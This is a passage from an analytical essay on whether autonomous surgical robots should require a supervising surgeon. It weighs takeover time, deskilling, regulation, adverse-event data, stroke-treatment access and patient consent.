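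Research on driving gives some idea of how long people take to resume control of a machine. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017), 26 people using an automated car in a simulator took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over when asked to do so without an emergency. These figures don't transfer directly to an operating room, because surgeons are not drivers and people react faster when they can see danger. Still, such a wide range suggests that it would be risky to design a robot around the average surgeon's reaction time.

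A surgical robot can usually hold still without making the patient worse, whereas a car that stops suddenly on a motorway is in danger. Only the robot's stop therefore has to be fast, and the surgeon can then take the time to look around, work out what has happened and take over. Bleeding is the main exception, because the patient keeps losing blood while the robot is stationary.

A robot can also give the surgeon more time by slowing down near anything important. If it covered the last 10 mm before a cut at 2 mm per second instead of 5, it would take 5 seconds instead of 2. For SRT-H's two cuts, this would add six seconds to the operation. Stopping completely before each cut would take a little longer, but the surgeon would no longer have to react before a moving instrument reached the tissue. The claim that the surgeon can take over in time is therefore fairly plausible if the robot stops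 before each irreversible step, but weak if the surgeon has to interrupt a moving instrument.

### Knowing what the robot is about to do

Situation awareness means knowing what is happening in the operation, what it means and what is likely to come next. In the bile duct example, the surgeon has to see the tube between the blades, recognise it as the main duct and realise that the robot will cut it next. A surgeon who only sees the scissors near a tube doesn't yet have a reason to press the pedal.

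Supervising can make this harder. Agler warns that people who interact less with a device may lose track of the patient's condition or the device's. A surgeon who dissects by hand learns where the duct runs by uncovering it, and notices if it is wider than it should be. A supervisor watching the robot do the same dissection sees the anatomy but doesn't have to decide, at each stroke, what to cut next.

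Researchers who study pilots measure situation awareness by freezing a flight simulator without warning, blanking the displays and asking the pilot questions. In a surgical simulator, they could freeze the operation just before the cut and ask the supervising surgeon which tube has clips on it, how many clips there are and what the robot will do next. A surgeon who can't answer is not ready to take over, even if they seem to be watching closely.

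A robot can help by announcing its next move. SRT-H, for example, could display its English instructions or read them aloud a few seconds before acting. If the instruction were "Cut the left tube", the surgeon couldn't tell from the wording alone whether the robot had identified the correct duct. An announcement would be more useful if it named the structure and outlined it on the screen, because the surgeon could then disagree with the identification.

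Cho and colleagues describe more elaborate previews, such as a "digital twin", a computer model of the robot and the patient's anatomy in which the surgeon can watch a movement before the real robot makes it. Vörös and colleagues built a system for placing screws in the spine that displays the planned path over the surgeon's view and lets the surgeon adjust it during the operation. These methods probably suit bone best, because a preview of soft tissue could be wrong by the time the robot moved.

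The robot can also vary how much it does according to its confidence, as STAR did. In an experiment by Saeidi and colleagues, cited by Cho and colleagues, STAR's operator spent less time working than with purely manual control, and safety did not suffer. Handing over when confidence falls makes sense, but it gives the surgeon control just when the operation has become difficult, perhaps after several minutes with little to do. A robot that detected a gradual fall in its confidence could warn the surgeon earlier, and it should stop moving before it hands over.

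Some errors are hard to see even for a surgeon who is looking for them. Robots that work on the spine depend on registration, which matches the patient's position to the scan, and most carry out their plan without checking that match independently. In an earlier experiment by Cho and colleagues, people looked at different displays of the match between X-ray images and a three-dimensional scan. They could distinguish larger errors from smaller ones better than chance, but not well enough to rely on. Software doesn't solve the problem either. An automatic checker by Varnavas and colleagues failed in more than 6 per cent of cases, even in the application it was designed for.

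Geshvadi and colleagues took a more modest approach for brain tumours, showing how confidence in the match varies from place to place. A surgeon could see, for example, that the match is good near the surface but doubtful at the tumour's deepest edge. This suggests where to slow down, though it doesn't identify an error. Cho and colleagues caution that people behave differently when the stakes seem real, so a display that works in a laboratory may not work during an operation.

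### Keeping the skill to take over

A surgeon can stop the robot just by pressing a pedal, but may then need a lot of skill to finish the operation by hand. Bainbridge (1983) pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* that people who monitor industrial machinery lose manual skills they don't use, yet are most likely to take over when something has gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual.

The best-known medical evidence comes from colonoscopy. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI software to point out possible growths in the bowel. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the software was introduced, to see how well doctors did without it once they were used to having it.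 They measured the share of patients in whom the doctor found at least one adenoma, a benign growth that can turn into cancer.

That share fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 patients to 22.4 per cent of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for factors such as the patients' age and sex. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies each, so inexperience doesn't explain the result.

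Loss of skill is one explanation, but the study was observational and can't rule out others. Nobody assigned patients at random to have a colonoscopy with or without AI, so the patients examined without it may have differed from the earlier ones in ways the researchers didn't measure. The doctors may also have been busier or more tired. These explanations are hard to dismiss because the detection rate with the software switched on was 25.3 per cent, still lower than before the software arrived. If patients and working conditions had stayed the same, a helpful program should have raised the rate. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations. The doctors may have been paying less attention when no software was helping them, a lapse that practice or a reminder might reverse.

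The software in that study only helped with recognition, so the study has little bearing on whether surgeons would forget how to stitch. But a supervisor must be able to recognise anatomy to see that a robot has picked the wrong duct. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) found a similar problem in pilots. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, they tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying was mostly intact, even among those who seldom practised it. They had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. A surgeon who returned to manual work after years of supervision might likewise handle the instruments well enough but be slower to work out where the duct was.

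There is little direct evidence from surgery, because hardly any surgeons supervise robots that dissect soft tissue. The closest parallel is open surgery. Keyhole gallbladder surgery is now so routine that younger surgeons may have done few open operations, which they usually need when inflammation or bleeding has made the keyhole one unsafe. Some of them never acquired the skill, and the same could happen to trainees who learn to supervise a robot before they learn to dissect.

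Hospitals could keep surgeons in practice by giving them some routine operations to do themselves. Suppose a surgeon is responsible for 100 gallbladder removals a year and a robot does 90. If the other ten are the ones the robot can't manage, the surgeon does only difficult operations and gets no routine practice. Giving the surgeon 20 of the robot's ordinary cases would help, but if the robot had become safer than the surgeon, those 20 patients would take a small extra risk to benefit later patients. Simulator sessions avoid that problem, though they don't prepare surgeons as well for real bleeding.

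### Stopping, undocking and opening the abdomen

A surgeon also needs separate commands for stopping the robot and for making it release tissue. Freezing in place is a good default for the stop command because it leaves the next decision to a person. If the robot is pressing on a bleeding artery, freezing keeps the pressure on, whereas letting go could be disastrous. But if its scissors are half closed on the main bile duct, the surgeon will want to open them. The team also needs a mechanical way to open the jaws in case the motors fail.

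The surgeon should not be the only person who can stop the robot. People at the table may see a problem first, and an unnecessary stop delays the operation by a few seconds. A nurse who expects a reprimand for pressing the button will hesitate, so the team should agree beforehand that anyone may press it.

After stopping the robot, the surgeon can often continue by teleoperating the same arms from the console. This is the quickest form of takeover, and it suits cases where the software has made an error but the arms still work. If an arm has failed or the camera is covered in blood, the team has to undock the robot by withdrawing the instruments, detaching the arms from the ports and moving the machine away from the table. The surgeon can then carry on with ordinary keyhole instruments or convert to open surgery by making a larger cut in the abdomen.

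A surgeon at a console isn't sterile and has to put on a gown and gloves before touching the patient, so somebody already at the table has to act first. For example, if a vessel is losing 150 ml of blood a minute and it takes four minutes to undock the robot and open the abdomen, the patient loses 600 ml, which is more than a standard blood donation. An assistant who can press on the vessel with an instrument or gauze may prevent most of that loss. For an operation with an autonomous robot, it would be sensible to have the supervising surgeon gowned and standing at the table, or to have another surgeon there who can open the abdomen.

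A surgeon on call in another city can't do any of this personally. They might be able to stop the robot or move its arms remotely, but the patient would still need someone in the room who could convert to open surgery. That makes autonomous robots less promising for places with no surgeon, at least for operations in which serious bleeding is possible.

### What American rules ask for

In September 2026, the FDA published draft guidance on what manufacturers should submit before they sell a robotically assisted surgical device. FDA's *CDRH New* (2026) lists it under 24 September. *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* (Kelly, 2026) reports that it covers subjects including system stability and delays, control of the instruments' motion and position, the surgeon's view, labelling, training and clinical data. Several of these affect takeover. For example, a system delay adds directly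 to the time needed to stop, and training affects whether the surgeon can carry on afterwards.

However, the FDA's draft covers teleoperated systems under the direct control or supervision of a qualified practitioner, according to *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems*, a summary by the insurer Medmarc. It excludes autonomous robots and remote teleoperation, in which the console is outside the patient's operating room. The FDA notes that some of its recommendations may still be relevant to these systems.

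The word "supervision" could cause confusion. A robot that clips a duct by itself while a surgeon watches is supervised in the ordinary sense, but it is also autonomous, so it seems to fall outside the draft. The FDA's older description of the field, *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems*, doesn't resolve this. It states that a robotically assisted device isn't really a robot because it can't perform surgery without direct human control. That is true of the da Vinci, but it fits less well with the bone-milling robot and the prostate water jet, which the FDA has also cleared.

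The draft is also only a set of recommendations, and it may change. RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance* reports that industry and patient groups want the FDA to limit the cybersecurity requirements, align the draft with its other guidance and address questions about animal testing and simulation. The simulation questions could matter for takeover, since a simulator is the safest place to test whether surgeons can stop a robot in time. Taylor's (2026) *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* reports that surgical robots are on the agency's list of guidance priorities for fiscal year 2027.

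The FDA scheduled a separate public workshop on autonomous and remotely operated robots for 2 and 3 December 2026. Its notice, *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities* (2026), describes a forum where manufacturers, clinicians, patients and others can share their experience and help the agency evaluate benefits and risks. Medmarc lists terminology, technical considerations and future policy among the topics. The FDA is still asking for views on terminology, so it is some way from setting a minimum takeover time.

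There may not be long to decide what a surgeon needs in order to take over. Medmarc reports that ARPA-H, an American agency that funds health research, is offering up to $175.3 million over five years for autonomous surgical robots, including some that would travel through blood vessels to treat strokes. Stroke treatment is urgent and specialists are often far away, so hospitals would have a strong reason to use such a robot with the specialist on call.

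Another FDA document hints at how the agency might treat supervision. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) summarises an August 2026 paper on devices that use generative AI, the kind of software behind chatbots. The paper proposes grading risk on two scales, one for how much the device does by itself and one for how much harm a wrong output could cause. A function that acts under continuous clinical supervision would rank differently from one that acts alone. The paper doesn't bind the FDA and isn't specifically about surgery. If the agency applied the idea to surgical robots, it would need evidence that the supervisor could actually intervene. Otherwise, a manufacturer could lower a robot's risk rating just by putting a surgeon in the room.

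### What European rules ask for

The European Union has a more explicit rule in Article 14 of its AI Act, which requires manufacturers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, monitor it for unexpected behaviour, interpret its output correctly and keep automation bias in mind. They must also be able to disregard or override the system, and to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar control.

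These requirements cover information and authority quite well. In the bile duct example, a robot that didn't show which tube it had selected would probably fail them, because the surgeon couldn't monitor it properly. The requirement for a safe state also suits surgery, where switching off the power may be the wrong way to stop. Article 26 covers skill by requiring the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. That should rule out a supervisor who can't do the operation by hand, at least if a court or regulator reads "competence" to include the ability to take over.

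Article 14 sets no minimum time for a surgeon to take over, although a stop button that nobody could press soon enough would hardly count as effective oversight. The oversight measures it requires depend on the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used, so a robot that cuts near the bile duct should need stronger measures than software that moves the camera to follow an instrument.

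The rule doesn't apply to surgical robots yet. The Act treats AI as high-risk when it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs an outside body's approval before sale. An autonomous surgical robot would almost certainly qualify, but a purely teleoperated one with no AI would not. These duties were due to start in August 2027, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed them to 2 August 2028. Robots on sale by then will generally be exempt unless their manufacturers change the design significantly.

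In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where the high-risk requirements don't apply directly and would have to be added through the medical device rules. Under that proposal, a surgical robot's manufacturer might never have to comply with Article 14 as written.

### Testing whether surgeons can take over

Regulators in either place could ask manufacturers to measure directly how well surgeons take over. Agler already lists human factors testing, which examines how people use a device, among the ways to reduce the risks of autonomy. In this test, surgeons would supervise the robot on a simulator while researchers made it select the wrong duct or move towards a vessel at unpredictable moments. The main result would be the share of errors that surgeons stopped before irreversible harm, because an average reaction time could look reassuring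 even if one surgeon in ten reacted too late.

Such a test would have to be large. To show with 95 per cent confidence that surgeons can stop more than 95 per cent of errors, a manufacturer would need them to stop 59 without missing one. Surgeons who could stop only 95 per cent would have about a 5 per cent chance of doing that (0.95⁵⁹). The errors would also have to be rare, because frequent errors would make the surgeons unusually alert. With one error in every 50 cuts, the test would involve 2,950 simulated cuts, spread over enough surgeons that a few quick ones couldn't determine the result.

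## The patient-safety argument

Requiring a surgeon makes patients safer only if the surgeon prevents more harm than the requirement causes, which is the fifth premise. A surgeon may stop a wrong cut or notice a tumour, but the requirement will make some patients wait longer for an operation and leave others without one. Surgeons may also do harm by interrupting a machine that was right. The official records of harm cover only part of this, because they come almost entirely from operations in which a surgeon was in control.

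### Reports of harm from surgical robots

*Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Iyer and colleagues, 2015) analysed 10,624 reports that the FDA received about surgical robots between 2000 and 2013. The reports included 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. In about 15 per cent of them, broken or burnt pieces of an instrument had fallen into the patient. In another 10 per cent, an instrument had moved without a command, failed to respond or otherwise malfunctioned. American surgeons did more than 1.7 million robotic operations between 2007 and 2013, and the researchers concluded that the vast majority went without a problem.

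These figures are old, and they have little bearing on whether a surgeon would notice a robot's bad decision, because the robots of that period made few decisions. They do show that patients sometimes also need a surgeon who can operate without the robot. In 780 of the reported events, the team stopped using the robot and finished the operation by another method, such as open surgery. System errors and camera faults contributed to 462 of these conversions.

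Such conversions seem to be rare. In gynaecology, urology and general surgery there were about 29 reported conversions per 100,000 operations. In a group made up mainly of heart, chest, head and neck surgery there were about 90, and reported deaths were about nine times as common. Alemzadeh and colleagues suggest that these operations are more complex and that surgeons had less practice doing them with a robot. They attributed about a third of the deaths they reviewed to the ordinary risks of surgery and 7 per cent to mistakes by the operator. For most deaths, the reports contained little or no information about what had happened.

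### The bone-milling disputes in Germany

Robodoc, which milled the thigh bone to fit a hip implant, was closer to the machines this argument is about. According to Caetano (2008), its American maker had no FDA clearance to sell it in the United States and marketed it abroad. An accident hospital in Frankfurt signed a contract for one in May 1994. Over the next ten years, about 10,000 patients in Germany had a Robodoc operation, and many of those who were harmed sued.

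Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided one of these cases in *VI ZR 323/04* (2006). A woman had a Robodoc hip replacement in September 1995. The operation took five and a half hours and the implant went in exactly as planned, but she suffered nerve damage that impaired her leg and foot. The court dismissed her claim. It accepted that using Robodoc was not in itself a medical error and that the surgeon had made no mistake. An expert witness said that the nerve can overstretch when a surgeon fits a new hip socket in a tight space, and that the surgeon cannot always prevent this.

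The patient argued that the longer robotic operation had raised the risk to her nerve. The expert disagreed, but a 2003 study found more nerve damage with Robodoc than with manual surgery. Other evidence is also hard to interpret. A research review found no proven benefit and signs of more complications, while an assessment of 44 malpractice claims found the usual complications of hip replacement and none specific to the robot.

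The case is a poor test of whether a surgeon can catch a robot's errors, because nobody showed that the robot had made one. But it illustrates why the accuracy of a cut is a weak measure of safety. A robot can mill a bone precisely and still leave patients worse off if setting it up prolongs the operation or the surrounding work becomes harder.

### AI-guided devices in 2025 and 2026

More recent reports concern TruDi, a navigation system that tracks a surgeon's instruments inside the patient's head during sinus surgery. Its seller, Acclarent, added machine learning to it in 2021. In the roughly three years before that, the FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury, according to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). The FDA has since received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events. At least ten people were injured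 between late 2021 and November 2025, and most of these reports allege that TruDi misinformed surgeons about where their instruments were.

Two patients had strokes after damage to a carotid artery, and both have sued, alleging that the AI contributed. Acclarent denies the allegations. Integra LifeSciences, which bought the company in 2024, told Reuters that no credible evidence links the AI to any injury. Reuters could not verify the patients' claims.

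If the allegations are true, they count against relying on the surgeon's presence to keep patients safe. TruDi moves nothing by itself, so a surgeon held the instruments in every case and could have stopped at any moment, but had no reason to stop if the screen showed a safe position. According to a court filing, one patient's lawyer told the judge that the surgeon's records showed he had no idea he was near the artery. To notice that the screen is wrong, a surgeon needs independent evidence of where the instrument is, such as a landmark visible through the endoscope.

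Reuters also found at least 1,401 reports, filed between 2021 and October 2025, about devices on the FDA's list of products that use AI. Only about 115 mentioned a problem with software, algorithms or programming. It cites a research letter that linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls. Of those recalls, 43 per cent came within a year of authorisation, about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. A recall can follow a fault that hurt nobody, and most of these devices are not surgical.

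### Why reports cannot give a rate

It is tempting to conclude that AI made TruDi more than ten times as dangerous. But the number of reports depends on three things:

reports = operations × true rate of events × share of events reported

Suppose surgeons do 100,000 operations, something goes wrong in 1 per cent of them, and half of these events are reported. The FDA receives 500 reports. If publicity then persuades everyone to report, it receives 1,000, although patients are no less safe. The published figures for TruDi do not include the number of operations or the share of events reported. Reports rose from fewer than three a year to about 25, but the true rate of events could be unchanged if surgeons used the system nine times as often.

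Reports of problems with surgical robots averaged about 550 per 100,000 operations between 2004 and 2011 and reached about 1,000 in 2013, while the rate of reports involving injury or death stayed roughly constant from 2007. Alemzadeh and colleagues point out that the manufacturer changed how it reported broken instrument cables in 2012, and that the FDA and the press raised concerns about robotic surgery in early 2013. They treat their rates as lower bounds.

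The FDA receives over two million device reports a year, according to its *MDR Data Files*. In *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*, the agency warns against using these reports to calculate rates, track trends or compare devices. Some reports are inaccurate, and many events go unreported. A report also does not necessarily mean that the device caused the injury, since a patient may bleed during a robotic operation for the same reason as in any other.

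This evidence poses a further problem for the fifth premise because nobody files a report when harm doesn't happen. If a surgeon stops a robot before it cuts the wrong duct, the database has no record of it. The database also omits the patient who died at home because the nearest surgeon was four hours away. Better reporting of injuries would not capture either case.

### The case for more automation

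Agler writes that autonomous devices may perform a task more consistently than people do, make fewer errors under stress, and spare clinicians the mental and physical effort that leads to fatigue. She adds that automating routine work could leave surgeons more time for complex decisions. For surgery, the evidence so far comes mostly from experiments such as those on stitching pig bowel.

Consistency helps some patients more than others. Suppose two surgeons do equal numbers of operations, and one injures a bile duct in one operation per 1,000 while the other does so in nine. A robot that did so in five would leave the average unchanged, but it would protect the second surgeon's patients and put the first surgeon's at greater risk. The robot has to beat the average to improve safety overall, and a patient who could choose the better surgeon should still do so.

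Access is the stronger argument, because without a robot many patients would not be treated by an excellent surgeon. Stroke is the clearest case. When a clot blocks a large blood vessel in the brain, brain tissue dies while the patient waits for treatment. In a procedure called thrombectomy, a specialist can pass a thin tube through the arteries and pull the clot out.

In August 2026, ARPA-H announced the teams that will share up to $175.3 million under its Autonomous Interventions and Robotics (AIR) programme. Four teams are developing robots to reach the clot through the blood vessels. The largest awards MedTech Dive reported are up to $33.7 million for Philips, $32 million for Magnendo, whose robot steers a wire with a magnet, and $31.1 million for Siemens Healthineers. The fourth team, at the University of California, San Diego, is working on a soft robot that extends itself along the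 vessel. The software company Kitware will build a simulated testbed for all four.

Two other teams are developing microbots, tiny devices that crawl or move untethered through the body. Stanford's device is meant to break up and remove clots.

The teams must demonstrate autonomous capabilities on a laboratory bench or in a biological model after 24 months, and fully autonomous interventions in realistic models, animals or human cadavers after 60 months. The programme's goals do not include treating patients.

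### Where the stroke figures come from

ARPA-H's *Autonomous Interventions and Robotics* states, without citing a study, that only 12 per cent of 335,000 eligible Americans have a thrombectomy each year, or about 40,000 people. The 335,000 figure looks high because it is nearly half of the 692,000 ischaemic strokes (those caused by a blocked vessel) that an American study used as the yearly total. A stricter definition of eligibility would raise the percentage treated, but there would still be a serious shortage of care, because ARPA-H also reports that more than half of Americans live over an hour from a hospital that can do the procedure.

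The agency's other main claim is that every 10 minutes of delay adds 39 days of disability and about $10,000 in healthcare costs. This comes from the same American study, *Public health and cost consequences of time delays to thrombectomy for acute ischemic stroke* (2020). The study used results from seven trials to model the rest of patients' lives after a stroke at 65. Each year, the simulated patients could stay the same, have another stroke or die. Treatment 10 minutes earlier gained them an average of 39 days of disability-free life (95 per cent prediction interval 23 to 53 days).

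ARPA-H's wording is misleading about the money. The model found similar lifetime costs for patients treated early and late, because those treated late needed more care each year but lived for fewer years. The $10,593 in the study is "net monetary benefit", which puts a price on health. The researchers valued a year of healthy life at $100,000, so 39 days are worth:

39 / 365 × $100,000 ≈ $10,700

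That accounts for almost the whole sum. Hospitals would not save $10,000 by treating a patient 10 minutes sooner.

The effect on health is roughly proportional to the delay, so a patient would lose 6 × 39 = 234 days through a 60-minute transfer to another hospital. Models from other countries give smaller losses. *Quality of life and cost consequence of delays in endovascular treatment* estimates that a patient in China loses 165 healthy days for an hour's delay. *Quantified health and cost effects of faster endovascular treatment*, which draws on a Dutch registry of 2,892 patients, puts the loss at 1.4 days per minute, or 84 per hour. The registry may be the better guide to ordinary hospitals. *Treatment time metrics and functional outcomes after endovascular thrombectomy* reports that most research on delay comes from selected trial patients or well-resourced centres.

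It also matters when the delay happens. A stroke blog, oc1dean (2021), quotes an analysis by Almekhlafi and colleagues in which delays after reaching hospital were clearly harmful, but the time from first symptoms to arrival had no statistically significant effect. People whose brains deteriorate quickly may no longer qualify for treatment after a long journey, which would make the journey look less harmful than it was. A loss of 84 to 234 days for an hour's transfer is therefore a reasonable working range rather than a measured effect.

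### Comparing the harms

The benefit of requiring a surgeon can be written as:

harm prevented = events the machine mishandles × chance the surgeon catches them in time × harm averted per catch

A requirement makes patients safer if it prevents more harm than it causes through delays, mistaken interventions, and people going without an operation.

Suppose a robot mishandles 20 events in every 1,000 operations, counting both its own errors and findings it ignores. This number is only an illustration, because nobody has measured it. For the surgeon's chance of catching them, the kidney video experiment provides two rough values. About 8 per cent of people who were busy counting instrument movements noticed the swab, compared with 47 per cent of those who were just watching. At these rates, the surgeon would catch:

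20 × 0.08 = 1.6 events, or 20 × 0.47 = 9.4 events

The value of having a surgeon therefore varies almost sixfold depending on what occupies the surgeon's attention. Neither rate comes from people supervising a robot, and noticing a swab doesn't show that a surgeon would stop a cut in time. Surgeons in the incision experiment rejected 39 per cent of the wrong suggestions. At that rate, surgeons would catch about eight of the events if every event were an error of that kind.

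The table applies these numbers to two kinds of operation. The years of healthy life saved by each catch are also illustrative: one in a gallbladder removal and five in a thrombectomy, where a torn vessel in the brain could kill the patient.

| Per 1,000 patients | Planned gallbladder removal, surgeon on site | Emergency clot removal, 60-minute transfer to a specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Events the robot mishandles | 20 | 20 |
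| Events the surgeon catches | 1.6 to 9.4 | 1.6 to 9.4 |
| Healthy days saved by catches | 584 to 3,431 | 2,920 to 17,155 |
| Healthy days lost through delay | None | 84,000 to 234,000 |

#### A planned abdominal operation

In a hospital that already has a surgeon, the requirement causes no delay, so patients are better off even at the low catch rate unless mistaken interventions cancel the benefit. If each mistaken intervention took 60 healthy days from a patient, about ten per 1,000 operations would cancel it. That could happen if surgeons treated many harmless findings or often overruled the robot when it was right.

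The result is less clear where surgeons are scarce. Suppose requiring a surgeon to supervise makes each patient wait an extra month, with gallstone pain that reduces their quality of life by 5 per cent. Each patient loses the equivalent of 1.5 healthy days, or 1,500 days per 1,000 patients. This is more than a distracted supervisor would save but less than an attentive one would. The estimate leaves out other risks of waiting, such as an infected gallbladder.

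A hospital with no surgeon can't rely on a robot working alone, because somebody may have to open the abdomen. For planned surgery, bringing the patient to a surgeon usually makes more sense, because a few days' delay does little harm.

#### Emergency clot removal

For a stroke, the transfer takes away nearly five times as many healthy days as the surgeon's catches save, even at the higher catch rate and on the Dutch estimate of delay. This comparison assumes that the specialist only watches a robot, which understates the benefit of the transfer, since the specialist would probably do the procedure by hand and avoid all 20 of the robot's events. But each event would still have to take 11.5 healthy years from a patient to outweigh the delay on the Dutch estimate, or 32 years on the American one. Few people aged 65 who have just had a major stroke have that many healthy years ahead of them.

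Transfer would be the safer choice if the robot were much worse. If each mishandled event takes away five healthy years and the specialist would mishandle none, transfer becomes safer when the robot mishandles more than about 46 events per 1,000 on the Dutch figure, or 128 on the American one. Staying below 46 is a demanding standard for a new machine working inside the arteries of the brain.

A slow robot would also lose part of the advantage of treating patients locally. The German court accepted that installing Robodoc, taking measurements and collecting data had lengthened the operation. If a thrombectomy robot took 20 minutes longer to set up, local treatment would save 40 minutes instead of 60, and the patient would gain 56 to 156 healthy days from those 40 minutes.

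The robot may also fail to reach the clot. Suppose it wastes 30 minutes before the team gives up and transfers the patient. A success saves 60 minutes and a failure loses 30, so if the chance of failure is f, the average time saved is:

60 × (1 − f) − 30 × f = 60 − 90f minutes

Trying the robot first saves time on average unless it fails in more than two-thirds of patients. This holds whichever estimate of the harm from delay is right, but it assumes that a failed attempt does no damage beyond the lost time.

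Many patients cannot get a transfer, or arrive too late for one to help. For them, the alternative to a robot is no thrombectomy. Campbell, Mitchell and colleagues (2017) reported in *Endovascular Thrombectomy for Ischemic Stroke Increases Disability-Free Survival, Quality of Life* that the procedure also lengthens life, so going without it is a serious loss. A robot somewhat worse than a specialist could still help these patients a great deal. It would not solve the whole access problem, because the local hospital would still have to diagnose the stroke quickly, take X-ray images during the procedure and care for the patient afterwards.

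The fifth premise is therefore plausible for planned abdominal surgery in a hospital with surgeons. It is probably false for stroke if a working robot is developed and "requiring a surgeon" means moving the patient to one.

### Supervising from a distance

A specialist could instead supervise the robot from another hospital. They would see the same X-ray images as the local team, approve the route to the clot and stop the robot if it strayed. The patient would avoid the journey and still have an expert watching. The AIR award to Siemens Healthineers will help fund an "autonomous remote endovascular robot", according to MedTech Dive. ARPA-H wants robots to work without "direct human input", which seems to leave room for a doctor who watches and can intervene.

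Remote supervision suits thrombectomy better than abdominal surgery, where a failure may require a surgeon in the room. If a thrombectomy robot gets stuck, the local team can withdraw it and transfer the patient, as they would have done without a robot. A torn artery is more dangerous, and a remote specialist could do little about it unless the robot or someone in the room could stop the bleeding.

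The team should not wait long for the specialist to connect. On the table's assumptions, the specialist saves between 3 and 17 healthy days per patient by catching mishandled events, while each minute of delay loses between 1.4 and 3.9. Waiting is therefore worthwhile for at most 12 minutes, and for less than one in the least favourable case, so the specialist should join while the local team is preparing the patient. With a new robot that mishandled 200 events per 1,000 instead of 20, these limits would be ten times as long. It would then be reasonable to insist on supervision at first and relax the rule if the robot proved reliable.

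The connection adds risks. If it delays the picture and the stop command by a total of 0.2 seconds, an instrument moving at 5 mm per second travels an extra millimetre, which matters in a vessel only a few millimetres wide. If the connection fails completely, the robot can't hold still until the connection is restored, as it could in most operations, because the brain is still short of blood. The local team needs to know in advance whether the robot should carry on, withdraw or wait for a fixed time.

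Hospitals will also want each specialist to supervise several robots, since specialists are scarce. Suppose one person watches three procedures and each needs their full attention 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others. When one robot needs help, the chance that at least one of the other two needs it as well is:

1 − 0.9² = 19 per cent

With six procedures, the figure is 41 per cent. A second specialist on standby would reduce the risk. Having the robots pause for approval at different times would also reduce it, but each pause would use up some of the time the robot was meant to save the patient.

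## Consent, responsibility and trust

A hospital could have good reasons to involve a clinician even if the clinician didn't prevent any injuries. Patients have a right to decide what happens to their bodies, somebody has to be accountable when an operation goes wrong, and many people want a person to look after them. These reasons call for different kinds of involvement, some of which don't require anyone to watch the robot.

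### Consent to unexpected treatment

The argument from consent has three steps:

1. A patient's agreement covers the operation they discussed and little else.
2. Some operations turn up a problem outside that agreement while the patient is asleep.
3. Somebody must therefore judge whether the team may treat the problem now or has to wait, and that takes a clinician.

Courts accepted the first step more than a century ago. In *Mohr v. Williams* (1905), a woman in St Paul, Minnesota, had agreed to an operation on her right ear. Once she was unconscious, the surgeon examined her left ear thoroughly for the first time, found it in a worse state than the right, and operated on it instead. She sued him for assault and battery, saying the operation had greatly impaired her hearing, although the court accepted that it was skilfully done and generally beneficial.

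A jury awarded her $14,322.50. The trial judge thought this excessive and ordered a new trial. The Minnesota Supreme Court upheld that order but refused to throw out her claim. Brown wrote that a patient authorises a surgeon to operate "to the extent of the consent given, but no further". He made an exception for a problem that the surgeon discovers during an authorised operation and that would endanger the patient's life or health if left untreated. The diseased ear didn't clearly qualify, because the surgeon had found it in a separate examination and a jury would have to decide whether it needed immediate treatment. The woman's family doctor was in the room and didn't object, but she had asked him there to calm her nerves, not to make decisions for her.

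A surgeon can therefore wrong a patient by doing a good operation, which is why this argument doesn't depend on outcomes.

The exception did apply in a Canadian case, Marshall v. Curry (1933), which *No waiver necessary for a medical emergency* summarises. A surgeon repairing a hernia found that the patient's left testicle was severely damaged and removed it. The court dismissed the patient's claim because neither man had expected the problem and the surgeon had acted to protect the patient's health and possibly his life. Case Judgments' *Murray v McMurchy* describes a 1949 case in which the exception did not apply. During a Caesarean section, a surgeon sterilised a woman because her fibroids might cause trouble in future. The court awarded her $3,000 because the fibroids did not require sterilisation that day. The general consent form her husband had signed did not authorise the sterilisation.

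The main difference between the two Canadian cases is whether the treatment could wait until the patient woke up. By that test, the surgeons could not have justified the biopsies in Colombo as an emergency, because a week's delay would not have endangered anyone. They would have needed the patient to agree beforehand, at least to small extra steps of that kind.

Similarly, under the General Medical Council's current guidance, *Decision making and consent* (2020), British doctors should not go beyond what the patient has agreed to except in an emergency. If the doctor might be able to do something further once the patient is under anaesthetic, they should discuss it beforehand and ask whether the patient would object or want more time to think.

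### Deciding in advance

That advice suggests an objection to the third step. If patients can state their wishes before the operation, a computer could store those wishes and a robot could follow them, perhaps more faithfully than a surgeon would. PastPaperHero's *Mulloy v. Hop Sang* outlines a 1935 Canadian case in which a surgeon amputated a patient's hand after the patient had refused to allow it. The trial judge found that the amputation was medically necessary and competently performed, but he still rejected the surgeon's claim for his fee and awarded the patient $50. The appeal court agreed. A machine that checked for a recorded refusal before cutting would have followed this patient's wishes better than his surgeon did.

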